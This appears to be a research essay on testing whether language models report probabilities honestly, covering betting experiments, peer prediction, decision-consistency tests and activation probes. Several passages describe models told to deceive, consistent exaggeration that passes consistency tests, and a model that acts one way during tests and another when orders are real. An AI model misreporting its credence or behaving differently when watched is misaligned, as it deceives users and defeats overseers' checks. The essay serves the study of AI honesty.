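| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

The models evidently had some idea of which predictions were safest. But at even odds, a bettor who wants to maximise expected winnings should put as much as the rules allow on its safest predictions, so stakes rank predictions without giving their probabilities. We know that the predictions with the largest stakes were right 99 per cent of the time only because Todasco knew the answers.

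Some of the pattern may also come from timing. The average bankroll grew from 1 million to 6.7 million, which made large stakes easier to afford in later rounds. Accuracy also rose, from 75 per cent in the first round to 87 per cent in the fourth, as the models learned from the results. Timing could therefore account for much of the 89 per cent in the table, but not for the 99 per cent.

These questions are far easier to bet on than the airline's future. One is to find *x* if 10*x* + 28 = 128. A model betting on whether another model got the answer right can solve the problem itself, and after a round of 25 questions it has a record of how often each model succeeds. A model betting on the airline has no sum to check and no series of similar cases to learn from. The study therefore shows that stakes can carry information about confidence when the bettor has good evidence and quick feedback.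 It does not test honesty, because the models never stated probabilities that Todasco could compare with their stakes. He also acknowledges that he did little to convince them that LLMCoin mattered. Predictions were 81.5 per cent accurate with betting and 79.1 per cent without, but that difference could be due to chance.

### When no outcome will ever arrive

Some questions have no outcome to bet on. Suppose the government lent the airline money last year, and someone asks whether the airline would have collapsed without the loan. Nobody will ever find out, but a tester can ask several forecasters and reward each according to the others' answers.

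Rewarding people for giving the same answer does not work well. In Lehmann's example, two people earn a reward if they give the same label to a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Forecasters rewarded this way would try to guess the probability that most others would give.

Peer prediction instead rewards a report for how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose two analysts examine different parts of the airline's accounts. Both start with a credence of 0.5 that the airline would have collapsed. Each part of the accounts has an 80 per cent chance of looking bad if the airline would have collapsed and a 30 per cent chance if it would not. An analyst who sees bad accounts should raise that credence to 0.727. She should then expect the other analyst to see bad accounts with probability 0.727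 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3, or about 0.664. An analyst who sees good accounts should expect the other to see bad accounts with probability 0.411.

The tester converts a report of "bad" into a forecast of 0.664 that the other analyst will say "bad", and a report of "good" into a forecast of 0.411. The Brier score then compares the forecast with what the other analyst says. If the other analyst is honest, it is best to be honest too. For example, an analyst who saw bad accounts expects a penalty of 0.223 for saying so and 0.287 for saying "good". But both analysts do better still if they agree to say "bad" whatever they see, because each then gets a penalty of only (1 − 0.664)² = 0.113. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people playing a simple version of this game soon learned to coordinate on false reports, and were less truthful than people who received a fixed fee.

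The tester in this example has to know the analysts' starting credences and how they would revise them. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this requirement by asking each respondent to give an answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted. If 60 per cent say that the airline would have collapsed and the average prediction was 45 per cent, that answer scores the logarithm of 60/45, or about 0.29. Respondents also receive a proper score for their predictions. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes in the collapse will expect that opinion to be more common than the doubters predict, and so expect a better score for stating it. But the method works only for answers in categories, such as yes or no, so it cannot directly elicit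 a figure like 70 per cent.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and found only sparse and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. Many experiments on the truth serum told people only that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring. That assurance worked rather well. In one experiment, people said they would give 77 per cent of their earnings to charity when nobody would collect the money, but 47 per cent after receiving the assurance, which was close to the 44 per cent given by people who really had to pay. A tester could give a language model the same assurance, but these experiments do not show that a model would respond as people did.

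Self-resolving prediction markets do elicit probabilities. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a design in which forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the market pays everyone else according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the final forecast in place of the outcome. If the final forecast is 0.8, someone who moved the market from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. Forecasters who all repeat the same figure earn nothing, which makes that kind of collusion less attractive.

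The final forecast can substitute for the true outcome because the final forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and has evidence of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each forecaster then does best by being honest if the others are honest too. The proof assumes that forecasters are indifferent to risk, start from the same prior probabilities, and have private evidence that is independent once the outcome is fixed. For example, if we knew that the airline would have collapsed, learning what one forecaster saw would not help us predict what another saw.

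### Can copies of one model check each other?

A tester could easily fill such a market with copies of one model. Because the copies have the same training, they meet the requirement of shared priors better than people do. But their judgments are also far from independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If the training data exaggerated the airline's debts, every copy would make the same mistake.

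Copies of a model give different answers because each samples its own tokens. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case and give several probabilities after each one. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the passages. However, the copies had all received the same evidence, so most of these differences need not reflect new information about the event.

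Models from different companies also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and do so more often when they are related or more accurate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. His figure probably exaggerates the dependence, because he calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes were the same for all three models. If two people forecast fair coin tosses, and their forecasts varied independently around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 by this measure.

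Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, some of which they told to deceive. A separate model estimated the probability of one copy's answer before and after reading another's. The copy whose answer it had read scored the increase in the logarithm of that probability. With a scoring model of 7 billion parameters, the honest copies scored higher than a single deceiver, but the deceivers scored higher when they made up half the group or more. With a much smaller scoring model, the honest copies usually still scored higher when half the group were deceivers, but the results were mixed when three of the four were. The questions came mostly from exams and had known answers, which the scoring did not use.

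In that experiment, the researchers gave different copies different instructions, but a habit learned in training would affect all of them. A tester could make the copies' evidence more independent by giving each a different part of the airline's accounts, but the copies would still share the habit. Suppose every copy has a credence of 90 per cent but has learned to say 70. In a self-resolving market, the final forecast will then be 70 per cent, and a copy that honestly said 90 would earn less than one that said 70.

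## Do the model's decisions fit the probability it states?

A bet gives a language model no incentive to be honest if the winnings don't affect its behavior. But assistants now make many decisions in their ordinary work, and a tester can compare those decisions with the probabilities the assistants state.

Suppose a court will rule by 1 December on whether two paper mills can merge, and one of the mills will close if the court blocks the merger. A publisher asks an assistant how likely the court is to block it, and the assistant answers "30 per cent". In another session, the same assistant is managing the publisher's supplies and orders three months of extra paper. The order alone doesn't show that the assistant's credence is higher than 30 per cent, because it may just put a high priority on not running out of paper.

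In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Khurram Yamin, Jingjing Tang and colleagues avoid this problem with tests that make no assumption about how heavily the model weighs each kind of mistake. However, these tests require many cases instead of one.

### When a choice adds to the number

Suppose a model reads descriptions of 200 patients and gives each a 30 per cent chance of having heart disease. In separate sessions, it reads the same descriptions and decides whether to diagnose the disease. It diagnoses 80 patients, of whom 36 (45 per cent) have it. Of the 120 it does not diagnose, 24 (20 per cent) have it.

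The stated probability of 30% is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 200 patients are ill. But the model's decisions separate patients who are more likely to be ill from those who are less likely, even though it gives every patient the same probability. Its decisions therefore reflect information in the patients' descriptions that its stated probability does not.

We can therefore test whether the model's choices help predict the outcome once we know the stated probability. If the model had a credence of exactly 0.3 that each patient was ill, and chose on that basis, its choices could not distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. It might diagnose the illness in nearly everyone to avoid missing cases, or choose partly at random, but neither habit would make it more likely to diagnose an ill patient than a healthy one.

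Yamin, Tang and colleagues prove this for a broad class of agents. Such an agent sets the probability of each action to maximise its expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on those probabilities. With one penalty, the agent usually picks the better action but sometimes picks a worse one, and with another, it is reluctant to depart from a default. The result also holds for agents that weigh losses more heavily than gains or exaggerate small probabilities.

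The test still assumes that the model's preferences depend only on its action and on whether the patient is ill. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.3 in every case but likes to diagnose older patients, who are ill more often. Its choices would then carry extra information about who is ill, although it has no further opinion on the matter. Yamin, Tang and colleagues answer that no observation could distinguish such a preference from a belief, so they count it as a belief. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what the model will do, but failing the test then doesn't prove that the model concealed an opinion.

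Random variation in the model's answers is a more ordinary reason for failing the test. Suppose the model's credence is 0.4 for some patients and 0.2 for others, but its answers vary enough that it sometimes writes "30 per cent" for patients in both groups. In fresh sessions it will still tend to diagnose the patients for whom its credence is 0.4. The stated number is then an imprecise but sincere report of the credence.

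### Choices that shift with the probability

A model that chose both its probabilities and its actions at random would pass this test, because we could learn nothing about anyone from its actions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues therefore also require the model's choices to shift steadily as its stated probability rises.

With two actions, this means that the model should diagnose more often at higher probabilities. The requirement is more complicated with three. The table shows invented choices by a model that can also defer, or decline to make a diagnosis.

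| Stated probability of illness | Says "ill" | Defers | Says "not ill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| 30% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 12% | 3% |

Deferring becomes more common and then less common, as one would expect of a careful doctor, so the tester can't require the frequency of every action to move in one direction. Instead, the tester scores each action by how much better it turns out if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. With scores of 1 for "ill", 0.5 for deferring and 0 for "not ill", the average rises across the four rows, from 0.11 to 0.35, 0.68 and 0.91.

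The tester does not know how the model values the actions, so a computer searches for the scores that make the smallest rise between neighbouring groups as large as possible. The smallest rise under those scores is the margin, which is about 0.24 here. A negative margin means that no set of scores is consistent with the choices.

### Four medical tasks

Yamin, Tang and colleagues applied both tests to diagnoses of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant colic. Each task had 200 cases, and they repeated every question five times. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

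In all 16 combinations of task and model, a statistical test showed that the choices carried information about the outcome beyond the stated probability. To measure how much, the researchers trained one program to predict illness from the stated probability alone and another from both the probability and the choice. The first column of figures below shows how much adding the choice reduced the squared error. In the invented example with 200 patients, the error would fall from 0.21 to 0.195, or by 7 per cent.

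| Model | Error reduction from knowing the choice | Average margin | Spread of repeated answers | Change when told the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 | 9 points | 7 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 | 9 points | 9 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 | 11 points | 11 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 | 10 points | 22 points |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Knowing Llama's choice reduced the error by about 30 per cent for diabetes, and knowing DeepSeek's reduced it by 22 per cent for heart disease. But the reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, so some of the failures made little practical difference.

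Poor calibration does not explain the failures. When the researchers adjusted the stated probabilities to fit the observed frequencies, all 16 combinations still failed, and the measured extra information increased in 15 of them. This adjustment can relabel or merge groups of patients, but it cannot separate two patients if the model gave them the same probability.

Most of the choices shifted in the right direction. The margin was clearly above zero in nine combinations and compatible with zero in six. Only Llama's choices about fever clearly violated the condition, with a margin of −0.011. A margin of zero is easy to get, because a model that takes the same action for every patient gets one.

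In a further check, shown in the last two columns of the table, the researchers told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so an honest forecaster has no reason to change its answer. GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed their answers by about as much as they did between repetitions of the same question. Llama changed its answers by more than twice as much, so at least some of its probabilities depended on how the researchers described the task.

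### Decisions can fit when probabilities do not add up

Yamin, Tang and colleagues also tested whether a model's probability equals the weighted average of those it would give after each possible finding, as the law of iterated expectation requires. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of heart disease and a 40 per cent chance of an abnormal heart tracing. It would put the chance of heart disease at 50 per cent after an abnormal tracing and 20 per cent after a normal one. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the model is off by 2 points, or about 7 per cent of its original figure.

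The researchers measured this error by asking for each probability separately. For comparison, they trained a conventional statistical program on the true probabilities and measured its error the same way. The language models were typically much less consistent than the program, and none was the best throughout. Models whose choices fitted their stated probabilities well did not necessarily do well on this measure.

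An honest model can make decisions that don't fit the probability it states. Similarly, a doctor can really believe a diagnosis is 30% likely, and act on that belief, without having worked out what every possible test result would imply.

### What a tester can learn from outside

Yamin, Tang and colleagues also prove that their two conditions are all a tester can check when the tester sees only stated probabilities, choices and outcomes and assumes nothing about the model's goals. If both conditions hold, some nearly rational agent that actually believes the stated probabilities would behave exactly as the model did.

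The proof constructs that agent by taking each stated probability as its credence and having it choose each action as often as the model did at that probability. The agent's choices then relate to the outcomes as the model's do, because the model's choices carried no information about the outcomes beyond the stated probability. Some set of preferences makes those frequencies optimal for the agent, because the model's choices shifted steadily with the stated probability. No further analysis of the same data could therefore distinguish the model from an honest agent.

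Yamin, Tang and colleagues caution that passing the test shows only that the tester failed to refute the model's report, and that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

Even simple deception can go undetected. Suppose a model states 30 per cent when its credence is 0.1, 50 per cent when it is 0.3, and 70 per cent when it is 0.5. Each stated figure still corresponds to exactly one credence, so the model's choices give no further information about its credence, and they still shift in the right direction as the figure rises. If the model diagnoses patients when its credence is above 0.2, it looks like an honest model that diagnoses them when its credence is above 0.4. A model that moves every figure halfway to 50 per cent can also pass for honest. If we assume nothing about a model's preferences, any consistent exaggeration can pass for an unusual preference.

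A tester can do better by giving the model a threshold for its decisions. Suppose the tester tells the exaggerating model to diagnose whenever the probability is at least 40 per cent. When the model states 50 per cent but its real credence is 30 per cent, it must either diagnose the patient against its own belief or withhold the diagnosis and contradict its stated probability.

### One number behind sixteen answers

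Smolin and Wilder gave models instructions of this kind as part of a larger experiment on whether a single number for each case could predict everything a model says and decides about it. The experiment tests interpretationism, since interpretationists attribute whatever beliefs best explain an agent's behaviour.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For every case, they collected three judgments of probability (a number, a choice of range and a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely") and 13 decisions, each in a separate session.

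Their statistical model assumes that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The stated probability varies around *z*. For each type of decision, the log odds of acting are

*a* + *b* × log(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where *b* is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes action more likely. The two constants determine the value of *z* at which the model acts half the time and how sharply its behaviour changes there. For example, with *b* = 3 and a halfway point of 0.2, the model acts in 8 per cent of cases at *z* = 0.1 and in 83 per cent at *z* = 0.3.

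Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference, so one number per case was enough.

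They also asked how much of this a user could learn from the stated probability alone. Suppose a tester can order 90 per cent of pairs correctly using all the other outputs together, and 87 per cent using only the stated probability. Guessing would get 50 per cent, so these are gains of 40 and 37 points. The stated probability then has 37/40, or about 93 per cent, of the predictive power of the other outputs. For the best models in the experiment, the actual share was over 90 per cent.

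This helps to explain the failures in the medical tasks. If a stated probability is an imprecise reading of *z*, a decision can carry extra information simply because it is a second reading. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the test with their estimate of *z* in place of a single answer, the violations were small for capable models, below 5 per cent on their scale. But this test was easier to pass, because they had used the decisions to estimate *z*.

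A stated probability could predict a model's decisions without being its degree of belief. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models without reasoning answered questions, reported their confidence, and then decided whether to give the answer to a user. Their reported confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. If a stated probability mostly expresses how ready the model is to say yes, it will fit the model's decisions well but be a poor guide to what the model thinks will happen.

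### Thresholds, costs and bets

Twelve of the 13 decisions help with this worry because their instructions specify when to act. Smolin and Wilder worded each instruction in three ways that amount to the same thing for anyone who wants the best expected result:

| Threshold: act if the probability is at least | Cost: a missed case is this many times as bad as a false alarm | Bet: points won if the event is true, against 1 point lost if not |
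|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

In the second row, if the credence that a patient has kidney disease is *c*, the expected loss is 4*c* from not screening and 1 − *c* from screening. These are equal when *c* is 0.2. The bet has an expected gain of 4*c* − (1 − *c*), which is zero at the same credence.

A model that was simply biased toward saying yes would struggle to follow these instructions, because it has to act on events it rates as unlikely and stop acting at a different threshold each time. GPT-5.6 Terra's halfway points were close to the instructed thresholds in all three wordings. This is the best evidence so far that a model's stated probabilities can be on the same scale as its decisions, rather than only ranking cases in the same order.

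The weaker models' halfway points did not match the instructions and changed with the wording. Because these models' decisions still rise and fall together, Smolin and Wilder suggest that the models may have degrees of belief, though not in the form of probabilities. If so, a weak model's "20 per cent" may correctly rank one patient below another without matching any credence of 0.2, and the question of whether that figure is honest may have no clear answer.

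Even with the strong models, a decision may fit the stated probability only because the model worked out the decision from that probability. Every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model could write that the chance of disease is about 25 per cent, compare this with a threshold of 20 per cent, and recommend screening. Decisions ought to work this way, but the fit then shows only that the model uses the figures it writes and doesn't show where those figures come from.

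### The belief of a model and the belief of one conversation

When an assistant gives the same event a probability of 30 per cent in one conversation and 45 in another, the credence could belong to the network, which is the same in both, or to the particular conversation. Philosophers disagree about which of these, if either, holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much the choice between them matters.

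In the experiment with repeated passages of reasoning by Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, differences between the passages accounted for about half the variance among a case's answers. If the answers had a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of passage would contribute about 7 points and the later sampling about another 7, because variances add (7² + 7² ≈ 10²).

They also collected all 16 outputs after each of 20 passages per case. Probability judgments and decisions predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same passage. But outputs that followed a different passage about the same case usually still had some predictive value. The network therefore has tendencies that persist across conversations, and it also forms opinions specific to each conversation.

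Whether a stated probability is honest usually depends on what the assistant believes in that conversation. Suppose it focuses on the judge's record in one conversation and puts the chance that a merger will be blocked at 45 per cent, but in another it focuses on the weakness of the government's case and puts the chance at 30 per cent. The difference alone doesn't make either figure a lie. To catch a false report, a tester should compare each figure with the decisions the assistant makes later in the same conversation.

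The medical study instead took probabilities and choices from separate sessions. This kept the model from matching its choice to a number it had just written, but the two could also differ because the model happened to reason differently in each session.

### Why earlier experiments found a worse match

These results look very different from those of Pal and colleagues, whose models often bet against the probabilities they stated. Part of the difference comes from which models were tested. Smolin and Wilder found that consistency rose with general capability, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are well behind the models at the top of their ranking.

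The bettors also saw a market price after giving their probabilities. Smolin and Wilder's models had the same file of evidence for every question, so there was no new information to justify changing their estimates.

The two tests also apply different standards. Suppose a model is told to act at 20 per cent but always waits until 40. A test like the betting experiment would count a mismatch every time the model stated a probability between those figures. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis would estimate a halfway point of 40 per cent and predict the decisions very well. Their high scores therefore show that the models behave consistently, which is a weaker finding than showing that they follow instructions. In a stricter analysis, the statistical model had to use the instructed threshold to predict decisions in a wording it had never seen, and the best AI models did well on that too.

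Written reasoning seems to matter a great deal. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on decisions with stated costs. In one example, the model decides whether to support a student who may drop out of university. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. Each model gave a probability and a decision in the same reply.

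When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated. When they reasoned step by step first, this fell to between 5 and 8 per cent for three of the models, but the other three still made many mistakes. So a mismatch can come from bad arithmetic about costs, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model misreported its belief.

In the same experiment, the small models' probabilities also changed when the costs appeared, which is more worrying for honesty because the costs are not evidence about whether a student will drop out. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues estimate that the typical shift, after allowing for random variation, was 16 to 24 percentage points for direct answers. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably prevent it. Either a model's credence stayed the same and at least one of its two figures misreported it, or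 the stakes changed how likely the model thought the event was.

Even in newer models, some decisions hardly depend on stated confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models answer exam questions or decline to. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a number of points announced in advance, and declining scored zero. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or 91 per cent, confident. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini reported an average confidence of 67 per cent but still answered nearly every question. Only 26 per cent of its decisions were the best ones given the confidence it reported. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

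These models were judging their own answers, and forecasting an outside event may be different. Declining to answer is also unusual for an assistant, whereas recommending a kidney test and not recommending one are both ordinary replies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models have a deep-seated habit of always answering. Such a habit would hide a model's credence, because the model would answer whether its credence was 50 per cent or 95. Decisions in which the model has no strong default would therefore make a better test.

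A model's decisions can fit its stated probabilities perfectly even if those probabilities are inaccurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task. A model that believes its inflated estimate and takes on the task is honest and consistent, but it will often fail.

### One merger and one ruling

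The publisher's question about the merger is harder to test than the kidney patients' cases. To check whether the assistant's choices carry extra information, a tester has to know the outcomes, so the test cannot begin before 1 December. Even then, the tester needs more than one ruling. The test requires many court cases to which the assistant gave similar probabilities, and the tester has to decide which are similar enough to include.

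Smolin and Wilder's main analysis doesn't require knowing how events turned out, which is a big advantage for events years away. But they fitted each model's constants on about 320 cases from each area. For the best models, constants fitted on two areas also gave accurate predictions in the third. A tester might therefore be able to fit the constants on kidney patients and apply them to a merger, but nobody has shown that this works for court rulings.

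The thresholds can still be useful for a single event. The tester gives the assistant the same file of news in several new sessions and tells it to order extra paper if the probability of a blocked merger is at least a certain threshold, which changes between sessions. An assistant that means "30 per cent" should order at thresholds of 10, 20 and 25 per cent but not at 35, 50 or 70. If it usually orders at 50 as well, it is not basing its decisions on the figure it gave the publisher. The tester should repeat each version many times because answers vary, and should include thresholds expressed as costs, which are harder for the assistant to match to a remembered number.

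An assistant that wants to hide a credence of 0.6 can pass this test by acting throughout as if the probability were 0.3. If the orders are real, the publisher will then run out of paper more often than the assistant would like. But an assistant that can recognise a test could avoid this by acting on 0.3 during tests and on 0.6 when the orders are real.

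## Can the credence be read from the model's activations?

An assistant that states a probability it doesn't believe, and acts as if it did, can pass every test that uses only its answers and actions. Researchers with access to the network can instead look for the credence in its activations.

Suppose a user asks an assistant in May how likely a parliament is to pass a pension bill before it goes into recess on 15 July, and the assistant answers "80 per cent". A researcher applies a probe to the activations recorded while the assistant was answering, and the probe gives 55 per cent. Whether this shows that the assistant believes 55 per cent but says 80 depends on how the researcher trained the probe.

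### How researchers train a probe

The researcher starts with thousands of questions with known answers. The model answers each one while a program records the activations at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token before the final answer. The researcher then labels each record, for example with 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. None of these steps changes the model.

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, 1.2 and −0.4, with weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −1. The sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, so the probe gives a probability of 0.73. The penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the model's answer was right, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if it was wrong. Training adjusts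 the weights and the constant to make the average penalty as low as possible.

The researcher then tests the probe on new questions, because a probe with thousands of weights can partly memorise its training labels. As a control, the researcher can train a second probe on shuffled labels. This probe should do no better than chance on the new questions.

The labels determine what a probe learns to predict. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on right and wrong answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Across 11 models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. Probes trained on a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

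### Searching for truth without labels

Labels are a problem if the aim is to find out what a model thinks about questions that people cannot answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without them. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and recorded the model's activations for both. They then trained the probe to make its probabilities for the two statements add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. Requiring one to be close to 0 stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every statement.

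Across five models, this method answered an average of 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own outputs, adjusted for their bias towards one answer. When the researchers tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's did not fall. This suggested that the activations could contain a better answer than the one the model gave.

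*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested the method on plain factual sentences and their negations, using a model with about 30 billion parameters. The probes satisfied both conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only between 50 and 57 per cent. At two of the three layers tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". They gave sentences without a negation an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones an average of less than 0.04. Those probabilities meet both conditions whether or not the sentences are true. The paper's probes trained on labelled sentences also did badly once negations appeared.

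The method would not have found credences even if it had found truth. If a probe gives 0.6 and 0.4 to a statement and its negation, its penalty under the second condition is 0.4² = 0.16. Giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead reduces the penalty to 0.0001, whatever the model's degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that such a probe could at best reveal what a model believes outright. It could not detect a credence of 0.55 about the pension bill.

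When a probe and the model's output disagree, some researchers have described the model as lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined disagreements between the outputs of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and probes trained on their activations. They used the word "deception" only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on two of the three sets of questions. More often, either the probe or the output was unsure, or each did better on different questions. On science questions, GPT-J's outputs were right 84.1 per cent of the time and the probe 88.6 per cent, but a weighted average of the two was right 90.5 per cent of the time. If the probe had been reading the model's real belief and the output had been distorting it, adding the output should not have improved accuracy.

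Liu and colleagues also point out that the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on many labelled examples, whereas the model was given none. When they trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two sets of questions and trailed it by 1.7 points on the third.

### Probes on forecasting questions

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues applied probes to forecasts of news events. They worked mainly with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. One question was which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. Most prompts also included a few news articles. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, and stated the probability that this answer was correct.

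The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer would turn out to be right, using the activations at layer 21 of 36, combined over the prompt and the reasoning. On 302 test questions with ten answers each, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were well calibrated below 50 per cent but too high above it. When the model stated about 93 per cent, it was right 70 per cent of the time, and when it stated about 75 per cent, it was right 44 per cent of the time. The researchers chose this probe after comparing hundreds on the same test questions, so its error may be slightly understated.

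They repeated the experiment with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, and ran a separate test on competition mathematics. In the mathematics test, they compared the probe with the best of several other measures, including stated confidence and token probabilities that they had recalibrated. They tested Qwen3-8B both as released and after training that rewarded well-calibrated statements of confidence.

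| Model and task | Compared with | Probe ECE | Other ECE | Probe AUROC | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | Stated probability | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | Stated probability | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | Stated probability | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Best other measure | 0.083 | 0.270 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
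| Qwen3-8B trained for calibration, mathematics | Best other measure | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", meaning that the model has a better internal estimate than the one it gives.

### Does the model know better than it says?

The figures for the Eternis forecaster don't fully support this conclusion. The probe and the stated probability had the same AUROC, so they were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probe was only better calibrated, and a developer who knows how past forecasts turned out can improve calibration by rescaling the stated probabilities, replacing every "93 per cent" with 70 and every "75 per cent" with 44. Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC does not change, and the improved calibration would not show that the model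 had known the new figures all along.

The probe also learned from outcomes, so it may have learned a similar correction. Comparing it with stated probabilities recalibrated on the same training questions would test this. Sarfati and colleagues made a comparison like this only in the mathematics test. Recalibrated stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe there, 0.125 against 0.143, for the model trained for calibration.

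A probe can still add information when its AUROC is the same as that of the stated confidence, because the two can make different mistakes. Suppose a model gives two right answers, A and B, and two wrong ones, C and D. Its stated confidence ranks them A, C, B, D from highest to lowest, and the probe ranks them B, D, A, C. Each puts three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the correct order, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. Averaging the two rankings puts both right answers above both wrong ones. If combining a probe with the recalibrated number works better than using the number alone, the probe must carry information that the number leaves out.

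*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) recommends this sort of paired comparison as the default for probe studies. Its own experiment involved predicting when shortcuts in physics problems would mislead a model. Adding activations to a combination of other measures raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the confidence interval for that gain just included zero. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that, after rescaling, confidence estimates taken from a model's outputs generally had lower calibration errors than probes, though a simple probe kept the best Brier score.

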